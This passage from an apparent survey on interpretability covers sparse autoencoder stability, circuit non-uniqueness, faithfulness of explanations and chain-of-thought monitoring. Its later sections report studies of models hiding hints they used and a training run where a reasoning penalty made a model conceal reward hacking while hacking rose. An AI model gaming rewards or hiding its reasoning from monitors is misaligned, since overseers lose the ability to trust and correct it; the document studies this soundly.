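As a control, they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic labels for the remaining features could still get high scores. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned, and reappearance across seeds is better evidence.

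### Why the verdicts differ

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds. The individual studies give very different figures, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Network | Entries | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | encoder and decoder both match, at 0.7 or more | 30% |
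| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 33,000 | same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | any decoder entry at 0.7 or more | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | average similarity of decoder pairs | 0.80 |

An average similarity of 0.80 is compatible with a shared fraction of 42 percent. If 42 percent of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.65, the average would be 0.80. Whether this is good agreement depends on how the features are used, because two features with a similarity of 0.65 point in roughly the same direction but may need different labels.

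Overlap also depends on dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and very small ones can overlap almost completely. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a 15-entry dictionary for whole sentences, where five runs matched 93 percent of their features on average.

More training data makes sparse autoencoders agree on more features, even after it has stopped improving reconstruction much. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Those trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but shared only 2 percent of its features by Paulo and Belrose's strict standard. Those trained on 50 million tokens shared 29 percent. In two of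 the paper's three example pairs of matched features, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. This suggests that the runs started from the same random weights, so agreement between independent seeds might be lower. Some features remain unstable even with much more data. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

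Studies differ on whether ReLU or TopK autoencoders are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders more stable, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, whose ReLU versions had almost no unstable features but rebuilt activations less accurately. Song and colleagues found the opposite, but their ReLU autoencoders had many rarely active features that differed between runs, so the training settings may explain the contradiction. A researcher can't assume either type is stable without training it more than once.

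### Changing the size of the dictionary

Even if every seed gave the same features, researchers would still have to choose the number of entries in the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether any number of entries gives features that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The tests used eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

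"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" "stitches" features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one to show that small autoencoders are incomplete. A feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller autoencoder was missing, while one that worsens it overlaps with a similar feature already there. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the autoencoder with 768 features.

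Large dictionaries have the opposite problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries could cover them, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries could instead have one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Training favours the nine-entry dictionary because its codes are sparser, although "blue square" is less basic than "blue" and "square".

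To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 dictionary entries of the first. It rewrote each entry as a sum of about four "meta-features" from a dictionary of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein became a sum of features for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's meta-features, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the meta-features accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the entries. The experiment shows that many features have recognisable parts, but not that these parts are the basic ones, since they also depend on the size chosen for the second dictionary.

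### When a dictionary determines the codes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a perfectly stable dictionary can still leave the codes undetermined. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder that uses at most $k$ entries at a time, there is another that gives equally accurate reconstructions but uses different entries for some inputs. The proof places two extra entries in the plane of two others, so every activation in that plane has at least two codes. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. To avoid this problem, a dictionary has to keep the entries that occur together sufficiently distinct.

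The standard way to express this is the restricted isometry property:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

Suppose this holds, with $\delta$ below 1, for every $z$ with at most $2k$ active entries. Let $z$ and $z'$ be two codes for the same activation, each of which rebuilds it with an error of at most $e$. The difference $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ active entries, and $D(z - z')$ has a length of at most $2e$. Therefore

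$$\lVert z - z'\rVert \le \frac{2e}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

and if both reconstructions are exact, the codes are identical. In the recipe example, the difference between the codes is (5, 4, −4.47, −2.24), which has a length of 8.1, but the dictionary turns it into zero. No $\delta$ below 1 is compatible with that.

Checking the property in full is impractical because there are more than $10^{90}$ ways to choose 40 entries out of 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations of entries that occur together in the codes of two actual activations. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property and use a related penalty during training. For two entries with similarity $c$, the penalty is $c^2$, which pushes entries used together towards right angles.

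They then prove that two autoencoders with this property and a low reconstruction error have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. The combinations of active entries must also be varied; for instance, no two entries can always occur together. The difference between the autoencoders' dictionaries and codes approaches zero as the reconstruction error does. While checking the proof in Lean with the help of GPT-6 Astra, they found that one assumption was too weak and strengthened it to repair the theorem. The result covers only activations like those in training, and doesn't show that the entries are the network's real features.

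Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design by allowing negative numbers in the code, adding the penalty, and replacing the simple encoder with one that refines its code several times. Together, the three changes raised the overlap between codes from 0.11 to 0.997 on artificial activations with randomly chosen true features. The results for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 entries and 40 active at a time, were less clear.

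| Version | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| with negative numbers | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| and the penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| and the refining encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that two runs typically share about 23 of the 40 entries each uses for an activation, and 0.63 means about 31. The whole gain came from allowing negative numbers, and the penalty reduced it. The penalty did help on activations from an image model, raising the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59. The refining encoder gave the most accurate reconstructions for both models, but also the least stable codes. No version was both more stable and more accurate than TopK on real activations.

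Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solutions. Another possible reason is that the reconstruction errors are far from zero, so the theorem guarantees little about these autoencoders.

### One label for many features

Researchers usually refer to features by short labels, which may hide differences between the features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, so each label covered about three features on average. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features in 18 layers.

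The average of three understates how many features share a typical feature's label, because most features have common labels. Based on McCann's list of the most frequent labels, a feature picked at random shares its label with at least 19 others on average. However, many of the labels concern grammatical number, so a more varied selection might have fewer shared labels. Adding the layer to each label would also distinguish some of the features that share one.

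The usual test of a label checks whether someone who reads it can predict when the feature is active. This doesn't detect collisions, since "plural nouns" may pass the test for all 101 features. McCann proposes comparing each feature with similar ones, using texts that activate one but not the other. A label that fits both features equally well would then do no better than chance. He hasn't yet tried this on a large set of features. Until someone does, a matching label isn't enough to support a claim that two runs found the same feature.

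### Thousands of circuits in a tiny network

A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. A full explanation includes the algorithm the circuit carries out and where in the network each step takes place. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one such explanation. They used networks small enough to try nearly every possible explanation.

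Their first example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three nodes each, and one output. It should compute XOR, which means the output is on when exactly one input is on. Several algorithms can do this. One checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and turns the output on if only the first is true. Another checks whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is, and turns the output on if either is true.

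Some researchers look for the circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues followed this approach by deleting parts of the network and testing whether the remainder still gave the right answers. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each node as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the node's inputs and activations. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

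Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They test a proposed location with an interchange intervention.

1. Run the network on two different inputs.
2. Copy the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables from the second run into the first.
3. Check whether the output becomes what the algorithm would give if that variable alone had changed.

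Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and both passed this test perfectly, in 159 locations altogether. Interventions are stronger evidence than correlations, but here they did not single out one algorithm or one location.

As the hidden layers widened from two to five nodes, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one valid location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks and in networks trained on simpler tasks, but only a weak connection between uniqueness and methods that make networks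 sparser.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit. Two algorithms that both pass may also both be right, if the network computes the answer in two ways at once. The only mistake would then be to claim that one of them is the whole mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can try every circuit in a large language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should explain why.

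### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction counts an algorithm as an explanation of a network if the algorithm's variables can be mapped to the network's activations so that intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching activations. Méloux and colleagues assigned each variable to a set of whole nodes. A real network may spread a variable over many nodes, so researchers also use alignment maps that transform the activations before assigning them. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that almost any algorithm will fit if the map can be any function, which undermines causal abstraction.

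The XOR network shows how such a map could work. Suppose that one of its layers has a different activation for each of the four inputs, and that someone proposes the algorithm with the variables "at least one" and "both". We can build the map as a table in which each row lists a value for each variable, the original input, and an activation. For the four rows that occur naturally, we enter the activation that the network produces.

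The other rows occur only during interventions. For example, we might take the value of "both" from an input with both on, and everything else from an input with only the second on. The algorithm then outputs "no", so in that row we enter any unused activation that the later layers turn into a "no". One is always available because activations vary continuously. When the table is complete, every intervention has the predicted effect and the algorithm gets a perfect score. We could do the same for any other algorithm that computes XOR, whether or not the network works that way, because the table itself supplies the steps.

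Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which rules out arbitrary tables. But this restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and if it doesn't, the search may miss the right algorithm. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a unique answer, as the 159 locations show. A sensible control is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the algorithm fits that network equally well, a good fit to the trained network is no evidence of what the trained network learned.

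### Stricter tests and less demanding uses

Some of the rival explanations would fail a stricter test. In the earlier example, nodes A and B each copy the input, so "the output runs through A" leaves out B, which can produce the output by itself. Requiring that the omitted parts make no difference would exclude this explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest going further and requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for anything it omits. They also suggest combining several kinds of test. Preferring the smallest circuit isn't enough, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. It is also hard to see why an entirely different algorithm should be false just because its circuit has one more node.

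Pragmatists reply that a useful explanation doesn't have to be unique. Critics of one popular method for finding variables objected that it could activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders answered that people could still use the results to predict and change the network's behaviour.

Leask and colleagues take a similar view of dictionaries, and recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. A researcher who needs features that others can reproduce can train several autoencoders and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries this way. Their dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and rebuilt activations almost as well, but they required additional training runs.

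But some proposed uses require a complete list. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing all of a model's features to verify, for example, that it will never lie. Finding no feature for lying in one dictionary would be poor evidence that the model will never lie, since a larger dictionary or one trained with another seed might contain such a feature.

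## Faithful to the data and faithful to the model

Even if every training run produced the same features, those features might describe the world inaccurately or have no effect on the model's predictions. Checking for either problem requires exact definitions.

An explanation makes claims about more than the case at hand. "Her history mark is high because she reads a lot" implies that her mark would be lower if she read less. Let $C$ be a set of conditions, which may include other schools, later years and deliberate changes such as a reading programme. For each condition $c$, the real process gives observations $x$ the probabilities $p^*(x \mid c)$, and the explanation $E$ implies probabilities $q_E(x \mid c)$. The explanation is faithful to the data over $C$ if

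$$q_E(x \mid c) = p^*(x \mid c) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

If the explanation covers only some of the observations, the comparison covers only those.

Faithfulness to the model replaces the real process with the model. Let $a$ be whatever the explanation names as the reason, such as an input, an activation or a written step. Let $m(x, a)$ be the model's output for input $x$ when someone sets that factor to $a$, and let $m_E(x, a)$ be the output that the explanation implies. The explanation is faithful to the model over a set of inputs and settings if

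$$m_E(x, a) = m(x, a) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } a \text{ in the set}$$

and if changing $a$ sometimes changes the output, since otherwise $a$ would not be a reason for it.

Neither definition mentions whether people find the explanation convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call that plausibility, and use "faithfulness" only for accuracy about the model's own reasoning. One of their examples is a system that learns from human-written explanations and then explains another model's decisions. Its explanations will probably sound convincing, but they need not reflect how the other model decided. If a judge relies on such an explanation when a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful one may be worse than none. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility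 as independent of whether the model was correct. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's ratings can't measure faithfulness to the model, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model. They argue that usefulness can't measure it either, and imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, although the highlighted words had no influence on its decisions.

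### Four combinations

Suppose reading improves students' history marks. Students in the front row also get better marks, but only because keen students choose to sit there, so moving a student forward wouldn't help her. Program A predicts history marks from reading hours and seats, while program B uses only physics marks. Each program prints a prediction and a reason for it for a student who reads a lot and sits in the front row.

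| Printed reason | Program A (reading and seat) | Program B (physics mark) |
|---|---|---|
| "She reads a lot" | Faithful to both: reading helps, and the program counts it | Faithful to the data only: reading helps, but the program ignores it |
| "Her front-row seat helps her" | Faithful to the model only: the program counts the seat, but the seat doesn't help | Faithful to neither: the seat doesn't help, and the program ignores it |

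A parent might believe any of the four.

The electrical circuit has several descriptions that are all faithful to the data, so faithfulness to the data doesn't imply identifiability. Identifiability doesn't imply faithfulness to the data either, since everyone who shares the teacher's false assumption about physics marks infers the same wrong abilities.

The same holds for faithfulness to the model. Two sets of coordinates for one layer can both correctly predict what happens when an engineer changes the activations, if each has its own rule for turning activations into outputs. Conversely, program B's printed reason could be the same in every run and still have no effect on its prediction.

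Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. But networks can compute XOR in different ways, so two models with the same predictions may need different explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption without defending it. They also argue against a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to establish for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is accurate enough.

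### Testing an explanation of the data

Suppose keen students average 70 in history and the rest average 50. At one school, 80 percent of front-row students are keen, compared with 20 percent of the others. The front row then averages 66 and everyone else 54, a gap of 12 marks.

An analyst who attributes the gap to the seats can test that explanation on held-out data, meaning students whose marks were not used in the analysis. If those students attend the same school, the gap will again be about 12 marks and the false explanation will pass the test. The test catches patterns that came from a few unusual students, but it does not catch a false explanation of a pattern that the whole school shares.

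Data from different conditions provide a harder test. For example, the gap disappears at a school that seats students alphabetically. The teacher at the first school could also intervene by drawing seats by lot, which would remove the gap there too. An intervention is the most direct test of a causal claim, but the result holds only for the kind of change tested.

When nobody can intervene, the analyst can fit the same rule separately to several samples. If a front-row seat appears to add 12 marks at one school, 5 at another and none at a third, there is probably no general law about seats. The seat could still have a real effect at some schools, since some effects depend on circumstances. Similar results at every school would be weaker evidence for a law than they seem, because keen students may choose the front row everywhere.

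### A network that predicted orbits

Vafa and colleagues used both held-out data and a comparison of implied laws in their study of planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its R-squared was above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that a rule leaving every planet in place would score about 0.998, judging by the reported errors. But when predicting one step ahead, the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's, and after 100 steps it was about 1,000 times smaller.

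Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star from their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples of forces to work out the rest. They fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

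They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in a larger set of 10,000 solar systems. To find out what law the new predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples gave five different formulas, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad \text{and} \quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

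Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The first formula above is practically a constant, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the method's predictions in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to find the law.

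All five formulas describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network, so they don't show that it contained five laws. If its predictions follow no short formula, a search that must return a short formula may well return a different one each time. The formulas are good evidence that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law, and a further experiment supports this. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets whose answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different values of these quantities, and different answers for similar values.

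### Objections to the orbit study

One objection is that the network never represented space accurately. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, and at the start of training its representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. *From Kepler to Newton* examined the released network and found that a linear read-out recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an R-squared of 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

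Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed this problem but wasn't enough to produce Newton's law. In networks that received 100 past positions, linear read-outs recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). In networks that received only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The networks with 100 positions also predicted better, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing a network whose read-out of the force was less accurate.

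An ellipse is a true description of these orbits, since a single planet around a heavy star follows one. If another star passed nearby, the orbit would no longer be an ellipse, but Newton's law would still apply with an extra term. The ellipse is therefore faithful to the data over a narrower set of conditions than Newton's law.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the fine-tuning itself. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear read-out of the force. On 50 sets of simulations with conditions outside the training range, the read-out's results had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after fine-tuning. A linear read-out of the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to read. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's record of speed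 and distance but not of mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun.

This may well explain the poor forces in our solar system. It is less convincing for the five formulas, which came from fine-tuning on stars with between half and five times the Sun's mass. The correlation of 0.91 is also weaker evidence for Newton's law than it seems, because it corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.83, which is no better than for the networks that fitted ellipses. A planet's acceleration is the change in its velocity from one step to the next, so any network that predicts positions accurately has to compute it, at least implicitly, whether it uses forces or ellipses. Vafa and colleagues similarly point out that when several descriptions of a system can be read from a network, a read-out can't show which one the network uses.

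Fine-tuning can also err in the other direction. Internò and colleagues tested networks on simulated supernovae, which none of them predicted well. A linear read-out of the energy had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values, but fine-tuning raised this to 0.71 by adding information the network hadn't contained. Overall, the orbit study shows that a network can predict very accurately without being able to apply the underlying law to a new task, but it doesn't show that the original network had no information about forces.

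### Newer models in invented worlds

Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose language models from 2025. Each model saw 450 positions and ten force values for each of five solar systems, without being told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a fairer test by letting them experiment in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as forces that reverse periodically or invisible particles that pull on the visible ones. In each round, a model chooses the starting positions and speeds of test particles, then sees how they move. At the end, it submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts the paths of new particles. To pass, the model must keep the program's error below 10 percent of the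 variation in the paths and score at least 0.9 out of 1 on the explanation. Another language model grades the explanation against a rubric written by people.

| Model | Prediction error | Explanation score | Worlds passed on one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 22% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7 | 0.29 | 1% | 5% |

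Wiemann and colleagues stress that the best predictor did not give the best explanations. The difference between 0.61 and 0.59 is within the margin of error, so this comparison is weak evidence. But GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds while its predictions kept improving, and both leading models had small prediction errors but often gave incomplete explanations. Worlds with hidden particles or extra dimensions were the hardest, which fits the theory, since predictions determine latent variables least. Both models now have stronger successors, and the jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that these pass rates will soon be out of date.

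*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses real scientific data and asks models for laws that fit held-out observations better than published formulas do. The models show some ability to find such laws but don't reliably choose the best of their own candidates.

A model can also state a law correctly and then not use it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to reason within invented physics. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so an object stops when nobody pushes it. In the hardest world, the models made 60 numerical predictions and always got the direction of change right, but 23 of the predictions gave a ratio that follows from ordinary physics and not from the invented rule. Explaining those 23 numbers by the invented rule would be unfaithful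 to the model. The test included only five trials for each model and world, so the share of such predictions is uncertain.

### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Although the chain of thought reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, the model may have reached it another way. Researchers often test this by planting a hint.

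1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question several times and note its usual answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours another option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Count how often the model switches to C.
4. Subtract the switches to C that would have happened by chance, which one can estimate from how often the answer varies without a hint.
5. Read the reasoning behind the switches and count how often it acknowledges the hint's influence.

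Suppose 60 of 200 answers switch to the hinted option, 10 of those would have switched anyway, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 20 of the 60. The hint then caused about 50 switches, so the disclosure rate is 20 out of 50, or 40 percent. Without the correction for chance, it would be 20 out of 60, or 33 percent.

Turpin and colleagues introduced an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations for choosing it almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering, and found that these also usually didn't mention the hints they used.

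Such models may still be an improvement. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but it used only one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. The result can also depend on whether one examines a model's reasoning or its final answer, since *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the two can differ in faithfulness.

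Planted hints are artificial, but similar problems occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. At least one answer must be wrong, and the changing arguments suggest the model was already biased towards "yes" and produced each argument to support it. A single contradiction could also be an ordinary mistake, so the evidence has to be a consistent pattern across many questions. In this study, models trained to reason were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

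### What an unmentioned hint shows

An explanation can leave something out and still be true. Suppose a model is about equally likely to answer B or C, and the professor's remark leads it to reason more about C. It then writes down a sound argument for C and answers C. The remark and the argument both affected the answer, but the explanation mentions only the argument. In a 2025 post, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a chain of thought may be highly informative even if it is "unfaithful" in the sense of these tests. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but on a task with many steps it may need the text to keep track of them, and the important steps are then harder to leave out.

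Researchers can test whether the written argument mattered by changing it. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier study of Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If a mistake in a step changes the answer, the answer depended on that step, whether or not a hint also played a part. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the text, the argument was probably decoration. (A model may also notice the mistake and correct it, so an unchanged answer isn't conclusive.)

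Defenders of hint tests can reply that the omission matters even if everything in the text is true. If the model would have written an equally good argument for B without the hint, its argument for C doesn't explain why it chose C over B. Someone reading the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour needs to know which factor decided the answer. *Lie to Me* cites work that calls this property monitorability. A model can appear faithful in what it writes and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

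The objection and the reply are compatible. A low rate of disclosure shows that the reasoning is incomplete, so it is unsafe to conclude that an answer had no improper influences just because none appear in the reasoning. A low rate doesn't show that the stated steps are false or had no effect. Researchers have to intervene on those steps to establish that.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less complete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that did this by accident. The engineers penalized reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, but they mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about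 them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. But features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty on reasoning, hacks were mentioned about as often throughout training, which supports Google's view that the penalty made mentions rarer. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

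A rough calculation shows that the wording alone would have been misleading. Suppose hacks rose in line with the features associated with them, from 100 to 126. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An observer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased by about a quarter.

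## Explanations of activations written as text

Because a model can leave things out of its written reasoning, researchers also try to describe its activations in words. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there are no correct examples to train on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training on reconstruction. The earlier example of the planned rhyme "rabbit" came from this method.

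### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder starts as two copies of the model under study, and one round of training works as follows.

1. The model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one position, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one word. It writes a text $t$ of four or five short snippets.
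3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only this text. It has the layers up to the one that the activation came from, and it converts their output into a guess, $R(t)$.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make its guesses more accurate. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and training makes those that led to better guesses more likely.

The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and report the fraction of variance explained:

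$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(t)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 0.7.

None of these steps requires the text to be readable, and in some early runs it became garbled while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It reads many texts that break off at a random point and describes what a language model would probably be using there to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This alone gives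 a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the word probabilities it learned from the summaries. The score rises to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the text stays in English.

### Editing the text to change the model

If an explanation describes something the model uses, changing the explanation should make it possible to change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the text in which "rabbit" was the planned rhyme and replaced everything about rabbits with its equivalent for mice, including "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line:

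$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(t_{\text{edited}}) - R(t_{\text{original}})$$

When the steering strength $\alpha$ was high enough, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on this model.

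The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt implied that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, which produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures what the model believes about its situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) suggests a weaker reading, in which the added vector may act like an extra sentence in the prompt announcing a penalty. The altered state would then affect the answer, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain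 outputs.

Both experiments also leave open whether the original explanation accurately described the original activation. The vector $\Delta$ comes entirely from the two texts, so it might push the model towards mice even where the model had planned no rhyme.

### Invented details

The explanations contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. General statements about the text's theme are right more often than specific ones. For example, given a passage about a royal dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king the passage never mentions. Statements that recur in the explanations of neighbouring positions are also more likely to be true.

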